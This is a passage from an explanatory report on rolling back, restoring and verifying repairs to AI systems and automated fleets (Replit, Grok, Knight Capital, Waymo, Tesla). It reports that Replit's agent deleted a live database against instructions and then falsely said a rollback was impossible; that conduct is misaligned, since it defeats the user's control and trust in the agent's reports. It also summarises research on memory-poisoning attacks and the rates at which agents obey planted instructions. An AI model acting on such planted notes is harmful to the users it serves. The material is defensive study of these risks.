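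Going back to an earlier version also doesn't undo changes an agent has already made outside the conversation. If the furniture shop goes back from prompt 42 to prompt 41, its agent will stop paying wrong refunds, but the money it has already paid will stay in customers' accounts. The shop has to find each wrong refund in its logs and decide whether to ask for the money back.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held contact details for executives.

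The agent then said that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote that it had worked, in posts that LatestLY reproduced. Other accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on how and by whom. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

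To recover the contacts, Lemkin needed an earlier copy of the data, not an earlier version of the agent. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, describes a rollback that returns the app and its database to a saved checkpoint and discards everything since, including the user's own edits. Any customer orders placed after the checkpoint would also have been lost.

Lemkin could have lost the data by believing the agent. A language model can give a confident answer about backups without checking them, so people should be able to see and use saved copies without its help. The agent should also not be allowed to delete them.

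After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the service would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, improve its rollback system and offer a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separating the databases is probably the most useful of these safeguards, because it does not depend on the agent following instructions.

Replit could offer a rollback because it held the database. If the agent had emailed the executives or deleted files on another company's servers, Replit could not have undone it. Vanlightly recounts that a few days later, Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, deleted files belonging to a man who was only trying it out.

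Before giving an agent a tool, an operator should work out how to undo each action the tool allows and how long that will remain possible. The operator can make some actions easier to undo, for example by having the agent hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, or move a file to a bin that keeps it for 30 days. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a customer's private details, the operator can require a person's approval or withhold the tool.

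### Weights that people have downloaded

A developer that publishes weights can put the previous version back on its download page, but this affects only later downloads. Careful users may switch when they hear of a fault, but someone who wants to exploit it has a reason to keep the faulty copy.

Suppose 10,000 people download a model before its developer discovers that it gives usable instructions for making a weapon. If 99% of them delete it, 100 copies remain, and anyone who kept one can share it again. The developer can publish the hash of the faulty file so download sites can recognise and block it. This stops only exact copies, since any change to the weights changes the hash.

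Developers therefore have to do more of their checking before they publish weights. They can first offer the model through their own servers, where they can still withdraw it, and release the weights only after a period of wide use. This will still miss faults that appear only after users retrain the model.

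## Restoring from backups without bringing the old problem back

An operator may have to restore software or data from a backup after losing it or ceasing to trust it. A backup captures a system as it was on one day, with that day's faults and none of the later repairs, so restoring it can bring an old problem back. The problem can also return if dormant code starts running again or if protections outside the model are missing. Other routes are an agent's saved memory and other models that inherited the fault.

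### Versions that predate a repair

Microsoft accidentally undid some of its own security fixes in 2024. The fault, CVE-2024-43491, affected the original 2015 version of Windows 10, which Microsoft still supported in two editions for organisations. Microsoft (2024) traced it to the March 12 security update, whose build number fell in a range that triggered a bug in the servicing stack, the part of Windows that handles updates. If that update or a later one included certain optional components, such as Internet Explorer 11, the servicing stack classed them as "not applicable" and restored their original versions.

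A servicing fault reopened security holes that Microsoft had closed, some of which attackers were already exploiting. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited the fault itself.

The customers who lost their repairs had installed the updates, so an administrator who looked only at the list of installed updates would have thought these computers were the safest. Comparing each component's hash with that of the latest repaired version would have revealed the problem. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-43491 Detail*, the US government's record of the fault, customers had to install a corrected servicing stack and then a security update. The order presumably mattered because the faulty servicing stack could have rejected the repaired components again.

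An AI operator can lose repairs in the same way. Suppose the furniture shop adds a €500 refund limit to its harness after a fraud in June. If it later restores the harness from a May copy, the limit disappears and the same fraud works again.

### Dormant code that runs again

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, and a counter stopped it when the order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program. They did not test Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop.

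In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme that was due to start on August 1. It was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a marker in each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. On August 1 seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, which cost it over $460 million.

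Knight's attempt at a rollback made its losses worse, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Staff looking for the cause removed the new code from the seven servers working properly. Incoming orders still had the flag, so these servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had restored its old software while the servers were still receiving the new kind of order. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the trades whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should do this.

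Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but this didn't reveal that one server had been missed, probably because the flagged orders that exposed the fault did not arrive until August 1. Before the market opened that morning, the company's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

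Old instructions to a language model can cause similar trouble. Late on July 7, 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, updated software connected to its chatbot Grok. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally restored deprecated instructions to speak bluntly, match the tone of the post Grok was answering and reply like a human. Grok then published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI disabled the chatbot after 16 hours, found the harmful lines by testing the instructions piece by piece, and removed the old code.

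xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If so, restoring older weights would not have helped. But xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the company had also changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

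Operators can prevent both kinds of accident by removing unused code and prompts from working servers. They can keep a copy in an archive that the live system cannot read, in case investigators need it.

### Protections outside the weights

A backup of a model's weights may contain none of the safeguards that made the model fit to release. For example, restoring only the weights that Fable and Mythos share would give a model without Fable's classifiers.

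Likewise, if OpenAI had reinstalled the flattering version of GPT-4o without the emergency change to its system prompt, the full problem would have returned.

Operators should therefore back up all the layers together, including tool permissions, spending limits and lists of blocked accounts. But restoring all of them can be a mistake, because the old safeguards may have weaknesses that newer ones don't, as Fable 5's did before its suspension. In that case, the operator should combine the old weights with the newest safeguards and test them together, because a classifier tuned for one model may miss harmful answers that another model words differently.

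### Saved memory

An agent's saved notes can carry a fault from one version to the next. In memory poisoning, someone plants an instruction or a false claim in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent saves it as a fact or a user's preference. Later versions may read the note and act on it. Restoring an older model leaves the note in place, and restoring the memory from a backup may bring back a note that staff had deleted.

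In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long such notes keep causing harm. They gave agents series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each task in a new session. They planted one instruction in material the agent read during the first task, so in later sessions the agent could encounter it only through its memory.

The table shows results for five memory systems, tested with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 series in which all the tasks were of one kind. The researchers had improved the wording of the planted instruction for each memory system. The last column shows how often, when the agent retrieved planted material, at least some of it came from notes the memory system had written or changed after the first session.

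| Memory system | Agent obeyed in the first session | Agent obeyed in at least one later session | Retrievals that included later notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 37% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 46% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 52% |

In all five systems, the instruction was more likely to cause harm later than immediately, partly because there were more later sessions. An operator who notices harm today therefore cannot assume that the contamination is recent. Deleting the original note would also have left the later notes in place.

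These agents started with empty memories, which made the planted notes easier to find. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed the kinds of task, agents obeyed the notes in at most about 5% of later tasks. With Letta they never obeyed them, but with Memora the agent still did so at least once in 45% of runs.

How easily an agent can be poisoned through its memory depends on the model as well as the memory system. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of planted memories and Kimi K2.6 saved 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence an agent's actions. Once a model had retrieved a planted memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations. Rolling back to a different model may therefore make an agent easier or harder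 to poison, even if its current notes are clean.

A note that nobody planted can also become false. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment instruction that is valid until June 30. If an agent saves the bank account but omits the date, it may send money to the wrong account in July. A note in a backup can likewise go out of date while the backup is in storage.

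### Cleaning a memory store

Removing bad notes without losing good ones is difficult. Chen and colleagues tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of model, harness and memory system. The planted content stayed in memory in 84% of cases. The researchers then asked the agent to clean up its memory, without telling it which note was bad. On average, the agent removed or neutralised the bad content in 86% of the poisoned cases, but it did this while keeping every necessary good note in only 56%.

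Success ranged from 21% to 93%, and both extremes involved the same memory system, A-MEM, with different harnesses and models. Operators therefore need to test the cleaning process on their own combination of memory system, harness and model instead of relying on the memory system's reputation.

Deleted information often survives in summaries. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, let its memory system make a summary, and then deleted the original message. When they asked for the secret, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it correctly in about two thirds of cases. It never gave the secret in otherwise identical tests where the agent had not received it.

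In another experiment, the complete secret was no longer in memory, but separate notes contained its parts and a rule for combining them. A search for the exact secret would have found nothing in those notes, yet three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

Saleh and colleagues traced each summary to its sources, removed every summary that drew on the deleted message, and rebuilt it from the remaining messages. No model recovered the secret in tests of this method, but the researchers had a complete record of which messages each summary came from. Many operators will not have such a record, so they should start recording the source of each note before they need to delete any. *Zombie Agents* (2026) makes the same recommendation after finding that shortening or summarising memory does not reliably remove planted instructions.

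Knowing where each entry came from also helps with planted content that staff have not yet identified. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a memory store that contained 30 harmful entries. The best was to delete everything from untrusted sources, which scored 0.64 on a scale where both doing nothing and deleting the whole store score zero. It missed harmful instructions inside useful notes from trusted sources. No automatic method could remove these without losing the useful part, so a person had to review them.

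### Models that inherit a fault

Developers often build a new model from parts of an older one. They may continue training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the older model), reuse its training data, or use distillation, which trains the new model on the older one's answers. If they later withdraw the older model because of a fault, the newer one may still have that fault.

Filtering the training data does not always keep an old problem from coming back. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations,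 such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, so it is a particular concern for a company that trains its models on data from closely related models. Such a company should record which model wrote which data, because a person reading lists of numbers would see nothing wrong with them.

A developer may instead try to remove a fault from the existing weights. Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, while keeping its other abilities. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run but can bring the lost knowledge back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after it.

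Rounding can explain why compressing a model brings back knowledge that unlearning had removed. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. If compression keeps one decimal place, both values become 0.4, and the change disappears. Newer methods account for this. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) consistently reduced the return of forgotten knowledge by changing only about 0.1% of a model's weights.

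Further training on harmless data can also restore knowledge a model had forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the form of the sentences in the new data mattered more than their topic, so keeping the forgotten topic out of that data may not be enough. In one test, text on a related topic restored nothing even after many training steps, while text with similar sentence patterns restored the forgotten keywords after only a few.

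Removed knowledge does not come back with every unlearning method. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) removed four topics one after another from three models, and the knowledge did not return after harmless training. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods and found different weaknesses. Methods that push a model's answers away from its original ones were generally better at resisting retraining on the forgotten material, while those that disrupt the model's internal representation of that material were better at resisting training on unrelated tasks.

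The same study found that multiple-choice tests often overstated how much a model had forgotten. A model may choose the wrong option and still explain the dangerous procedure when asked an open-ended question. Developers should use both kinds of test and repeat them on every compressed or retrained version they intend to release.

A record of which version each model was derived from makes it possible to find the descendants of a faulty version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that anyone who announces a recovery state which descendants they have repaired and tested, which they cannot reach, and what remains uncertain. If the weights are public, most descendants may be out of reach.

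### Orders to delete a model

Regulators sometimes order a company to delete a model because of how the company obtained the training data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had improperly collected from children.

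An order like this would achieve little if the company could later restore the model from a backup. The company therefore has to find every copy, including those on staff computers and with outside storage firms, and check whether the order also covers models derived from the deleted one. Encrypting each model's backups with a separate key makes deletion easier, because destroying the key leaves those backups unreadable without affecting anything else on the same storage. The company can keep the model's hash, which can't be used to rebuild the model, to recognise any copy it missed.

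A deletion order also removes a possible rollback target. If every earlier version was trained on the same unlawful data, the company may have nothing to go back to. A company that has doubts about some of its data should keep at least one usable version trained without that data.

### Choosing a restore point

An operator that finds contaminated data usually knows only roughly when the contamination began. Suppose the furniture shop finds a planted instruction in its agent's customer notes. The logs show that the instruction arrived between 10 and 25 days ago, and any time in that period is equally likely.

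A backup is contaminated if the instruction arrived before the shop made it. For a backup that is *d* days old, with *d* between 10 and 25, the probability is

(25 − *d*) / 15

A backup 15 days old therefore has a 10/15 chance, or about 67%, of being contaminated. Only a backup more than 25 days old is certain to be clean.

Older backups also lose more good data. Suppose the agent saves 200 useful notes a day, and each lost note costs the shop €1 because a customer has to explain something again. Suppose also that restoring the planted instruction would cost an average of €20,000 in fraudulent refunds before staff found it again.

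| Age of backup | Chance of contamination | Cost of lost notes | Expected cost of fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100% | €2,000 | €20,000 | €22,000 |
| 15 days | 67% | €3,000 | €13,333 | €16,333 |
| 20 days | 33% | €4,000 | €6,667 | €10,667 |
| 26 days | 0% | €5,200 | €0 | €5,200 |

Between 10 and 25 days back, each extra day costs €200 in lost notes but reduces the expected cost of fraud by €1,333, so the shop should use the backup from 26 days ago. If the instruction could cause only €2,000 of harm, each extra day would save €133, so the shop would do better to keep its current notes and clean them as well as it can.

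If the shop has a backup for each day and a reliable test for the planted instruction, it can look for the newest clean backup before restoring. It can test a backup from the middle of the period, then one from the middle of the half that remains, and so on. Four tests are enough to find the newest clean backup, which will be 18 days old on average. Restoring that one instead of going back 26 days saves about 1,600 notes.

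An unreliable test is much less useful. Suppose it misses half of all contaminated backups but never rejects a clean one. Out of every 300 backups like the 15-day-old one, 200 would be contaminated, and 100 of these would pass along with the 100 clean ones. If the 15-day-old backup passes, it therefore still has a 50% chance of being contaminated. If the test missed only one contaminated backup in ten, that chance would fall to 17%.

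The estimated period may also be wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the instruction arrived more than 26 days ago, restoring the oldest backup in the table has an expected fraud cost of €2,000 instead of zero. That backup is still the best choice here, but staff should search it for the instruction before restoring it.

The shop can restore the old backup and then add back the newer notes that come directly from its order database, which the agent cannot change. Notes that the agent wrote after reading other notes need more care, because they may repeat the planted instruction in different words.

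Each layer can have a different restore point. The shop has reason to roll its notes back 26 days because of the planted instruction, but it can keep its current weights and safety classifier. Rolling back every layer would discard repairs for no benefit.

### A procedure for restoring

1. **Isolate the copy.** Staff should restore the backup on separate computers, with no access to customers, payments or the live memory. In October 2011, nine months before its disastrous trading losses, Knight Capital used test data in a weekend recovery exercise. According to the SEC, one trading desk was still using the data on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

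2. **List the repairs made since the backup.** The list should cover every layer and include changes outside the software, such as cancelled passwords, blocked accounts and customers' requests to delete their data. A restored memory can otherwise bring back information that the operator promised to erase.

3. **Reapply the repairs.** Some have to go in a particular order, as the Windows updates did. Staff should then check the hashes of the installed files, because a log entry shows only that an installer ran. They should also remove any dormant code that came back with the backup.

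4. **Run a test for every past incident.** The tests should include variations, since a repair may work only for the exact case that prompted it. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier errors with changes that would prevent only the same error from happening again. For an agent, some tests should span several sessions, because a planted note may do nothing in the first one.

5. **Filter stored data before reloading it.** Staff should reload notes from trusted sources first and rebuild summaries from them instead of copying the old summaries. A person should review notes that mix useful facts with instructions.

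6. **Mark the bad versions.** Staff should add them to the deployment system's deny list, along with any descendants that have the same fault. They should keep the list outside the backup, or a restore will replace it with an older one. Downgrade protection can enforce the same decision on devices.

7. **Release in stages.** The restored system is a new combination of old and current parts, even if each part has worked before. It needs a canary and a comparison group like any other release.

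In an emergency, an operator may have to restore part of the service before finishing all seven steps. While staff check the notes, the furniture shop could let its agent, with an empty memory and no power to pay refunds, answer questions about delivery times.

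## Checking that the repair reached the fleet and worked

An operator that calls a fault "fixed" may mean that every copy has the new software, that the fault its engineers found is gone, or that the harm has stopped. Any of these can be true without the others.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

Suppose the furniture shop's agent has paid some refunds twice because it misread order numbers, and the shop sends out a corrected harness.

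| Claim | Evidence it needs | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy has the update | Each server reports the hash of the harness it is running | The new harness may still misread order numbers |
| The fault is gone | The agent correctly handles the conversations that went wrong, and new variations of them | Something else may also cause double refunds |
| The harm has stopped | Payment records show no double refunds over enough conversations to rule out luck | The records may be incomplete, or fewer customers may be asking for refunds |

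The shop can confirm that the repair is installed in minutes and test whether it fixed the fault in a day or so, but it may need weeks of payment records to show that the harm has stopped. Harm can also stop while the fault remains, as it did when Waymo kept its cars off freeways.

### Waymo's school bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

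Waymo's cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Because of that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could now drive on while children were still getting on or off, if the software classified it as being in the way. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September.

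Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of a September 22 violation in Atlanta, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On October 30 the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send the correction as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from November 5 to 17, and on December 2 its Safety Board decided to file a recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fault before the update. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, dated from September 25 to November 14, and knew of no collisions.

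The filing is good evidence that the cars received the update, because Waymo owns them and knows what software each one runs. It is weaker evidence that the fault was gone, because it contains the phrase "successful validation" but no test results. Waymo was more cautious about whether the violations had stopped, saying only that it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

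### Violations after the update

Austin's school district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district complained that five of the 19 came after Waymo's November 5 letter reassuring it about software updates.

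November 5 was also the day installation began, so some of those five cars may not have had the hotfix yet. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that district officials pointed to at least three violations after installation had finished. One was on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

The district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. On November 24, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, according to Shepardson (2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

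Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, suggests that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or avoided school buses by using the positions that tracking apps publish. With safety drivers, the new software would still have encountered school buses, so Waymo could have collected evidence about the repair while a person was ready to brake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order changes, is studying the Austin violations. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant (a person who advises cars from a distance)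 the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

If the car had the hotfix, as Waymo's account implies, the hotfix may have fully repaired the original fault despite this violation. The car did stop, and it moved only after a human assistant answered its question wrongly, but the danger to a child crossing the road was the same. Testing the driving software alone would have missed the assistant's error, so Waymo also needed to test the question, the pictures the assistant saw and the time the assistant had to answer. Waymo could also keep the car stopped whenever its own cameras suggest that a stop arm is out, whatever the assistant says.

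The NTSB also knows of a violation on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route. It has not yet determined the probable cause of any of these events.

### How long a fleet must go without an event

After a repair, a few quiet weeks may be luck. If the old rate predicts an average of *m* events in some period, and the events are independent, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−*m*)

| Events expected at the old rate (*m*) | Chance of seeing none if nothing has changed |
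|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4.6 | 1% |

At the usual 5% level, the data support the conclusion that a repair worked once no events have occurred over a period in which the old rate would have produced about three. The 3/*p* rule for canaries comes from the same arithmetic. If one event occurs, the operator has to wait until the old rate would have produced about 4.7.

In Austin, for example, the school district recorded 14 violations before Waymo's letter of November 5. If they fell within about 50 school days, the rate was 0.28 a day. At that rate, three violations would be expected in about 11 school days (3 / 0.28).

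This calculation treats the old rate as exactly known, but 14 events give only an estimate of it. A slightly different calculation avoids the problem. If the repair changed nothing, each violation was equally likely to fall on any of the 62 school days, before or after the repair. The chance that all 14 would fall in the first 50 is (50/62)¹⁴, or 4.9%, so twelve quiet school days would have been enough.

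Austin did not go 12 days without a violation. If schools closed for Thanksgiving week, there were about 13 school days from November 18 to December 11. At the old rate, the fleet would be expected to have 3.6 violations in that time, and officials had already counted at least three. These numbers don't show an improvement, but they are too small to rule one out. A fleet with half the old rate would still have three or more violations in 13 school days about 27% of the time.

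Two adjustments can change the answer considerably:

- **School holidays.** Cars meet few school buses when schools are closed. Two quiet weeks at Christmas would look like evidence to someone counting calendar days, but the expected number of violations is close to zero with or without a repair.
- **Mileage.** If Waymo halved its driving near schools, the old rate would predict 0.14 violations a day, and the test would need about 22 quiet school days. If it drove 50% more, eight would be enough.

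Counting encounters with stopped school buses accounts for both, because *m* is then the old rate per encounter times the number of encounters. As with a canary, the operator also has to allow for missed events and for repeated mistakes at one bus stop.

Passing this test shows only that the rate has probably fallen. If the repair had only halved the rate, an operator that waited long enough to expect three violations at the old rate would still see none 22% of the time. To be 95% confident that a repair removed at least nine tenths of the violations, the operator must see none over a period in which the old rate would have produced 30. In Austin that would take about 107 school days, more than half a school year. When the violations endanger children, a company should aim for this stronger result.

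### The federal inquiry in November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix on November 17, 2025. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. It has not found that the remedy failed, but the query could lead it to demand a new or wider recall.

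"A majority" shows that the violations did not stop, but it is weaker evidence of how often they happened. The fault was widespread for about nine school weeks before the hotfix was fully installed, and the query opened roughly 35 school weeks after that. If incidents had split equally between the two periods, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. If almost all the later incidents happened before the end of March, in about 15 school weeks, the same split would mean a fall of only 40%. Publicity may also have made people more likely to report violations, which would make the repair look less effective than it was.

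Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The claim concerns school bus citations, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). If Waymo is right, luck is not a plausible explanation for the lack of citations. Its filing linked 12 citations to the fault in about seven weeks, and at that rate the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November would have produced more than 30.

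A citation requires someone to notice the violation and issue a ticket. The September 22, 2025 event led to no citation, and Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras, while reports in Atlanta depend on witnesses. A quiet period from March 2026 would also not show that the November 2025 hotfix had worked, because violations continued for at least two months after it. Any later improvement probably came from something else, such as another update or better remote assistance.

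### The comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Waymo's Safety Board had also considered how often people pass school buses illegally.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, roughly estimates that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at passing school buses. Both figures can be true because a car may be very good at avoiding pedestrians in general and still break the rule that protects children who step out from behind a bus.

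Five human drivers and one Waymo passed the bus in Austin on January 12. People break the law too, but these counts don't show how often, because human drivers also make up most of the traffic. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by its encounters with stopped buses. Cameras on buses could supply both numbers, since they record every car that passes.

Even a favourable comparison would not show that the repair worked, though it could help decide whether to keep the fleet running in the meantime. A good safety record elsewhere may justify keeping most of the fleet running, but it is a weak argument against a pause near schools for a few hours a day.

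### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's safeguards might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update meant to strengthen those safeguards and show drivers more clearly whether the system was on.

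NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of these, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it.

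Most cars received the update quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists about 90% as remedied in the first quarter of 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025, which left 23,728. But NHTSA had already opened a recall query on April 25, 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons:

- The agency knew of 20 crashes after the remedy that fell into the main categories of its earlier review.
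- Its preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns.
- Part of the remedy worked only if the owner chose to turn it on, and the driver could easily turn it off again.
- Tesla had sent other updates that seemed to address the same problems but had not made them part of the recall.

PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in one test, with the in-car camera covered, NHTSA could find no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. This is direct evidence that the update left at least one weakness in place. Installation figures are also less informative when a safeguard is optional, because a car can have the update with the safeguard turned off.

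The 20 crashes show that the danger remained, but not whether crashes had become less frequent. From August 2022 to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes in its three main categories, or about 17 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall began could therefore be a large improvement. The count could also be incomplete, since some cars did not yet have the update and investigators had had little time to find and review recent crashes.

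Tesla's own data cannot settle whether the repair worked. The company receives data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If Tesla detected 18% of relevant crashes, it would normally detect only about three out of 17. Finding none would therefore be convincing only if at least 17 or so crashes would have been expected at the old rate.

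A remedy for inattention is also hard to test. The automation researcher Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road while their minds are "a million miles away". Testing the remedy therefore means measuring whether drivers brake in time for a hazard, not just using a camera to confirm that they are facing forward.

NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, so the inquiry is probably still open after more than two and a half years. In July 2026 the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). So a regulator can close an investigation because the danger seems small, without establishing that the fault is gone.

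### Who should judge a repair

The operator has to make the first judgement about whether the repair worked, because it has the data and must decide within days whether to keep the fleet running. It should not make the final judgement alone, because it would have to pay for a longer restriction or a second recall and so has a financial reason to call the repair a success. Koopman counts two failed fixes in the school bus case and asks how anyone can trust the next announcement of a fix.

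A regulator such as NHTSA is better placed to decide whether a recall has worked, because it can demand records and order further action, but it is slow. Almost a year passed between Waymo finishing installation of the remedy and the query into whether it was adequate. The NTSB can explain why violations continued, but its investigations often take a year or more.

A faster way is to agree on the test before the operator releases the repair. The operator and the regulator would define what counts as an event, how to measure exposure, and how far events must fall below the number expected without the repair. Defining an event clearly also prevents arguments about unrelated accidents. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who ran out from behind a double-parked car. That accident deserves its own investigation, but it is not evidence about how the cars respond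 to stopped school buses.

Whoever judges the school bus repair needs:

- the software version in each car at the time of each violation
- the number of encounters with stopped school buses, including those the car handled correctly
- every known violation, whether or not it led to a citation
- video of the violations and the questions and answers exchanged with remote assistants
- the dates of later updates and of changes to routes or operating hours.

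Some of the evidence that a repair worked should come from outside the company. Austin's bus cameras recorded violations that Waymo could not explain away, and a district without cameras has little with which to check a company's assurances. Chatbot conversations leave no comparable record for outsiders, so an outside auditor would need access to a sample of them from before and after the repair.

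Incident totals should also be public. Bot Mutiny notes that the total is confidential in NHTSA's document on the Waymo query. Parents in Austin therefore cannot work out whether the rate has fallen. Monthly counts of bus encounters and violations would let them track the rate without revealing how the software works.

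## Retiring a model, keeping it and bringing it back

Once a repaired version is working, its operator has to decide how long to keep offering the old one. Retiring the old version stops its faults from affecting users. It also forces customers to change products that depend on that version, and it may leave the operator with nothing to return to if the new version fails.

### From notice to withdrawal

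Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four states:

- **Active:** Anthropic fully supports and recommends the model.
- **Legacy:** The model gets no more updates, and Anthropic may deprecate it later.
- **Deprecated:** The model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and set a retirement date.
- **Retired:** Requests to the model fail with an error message.

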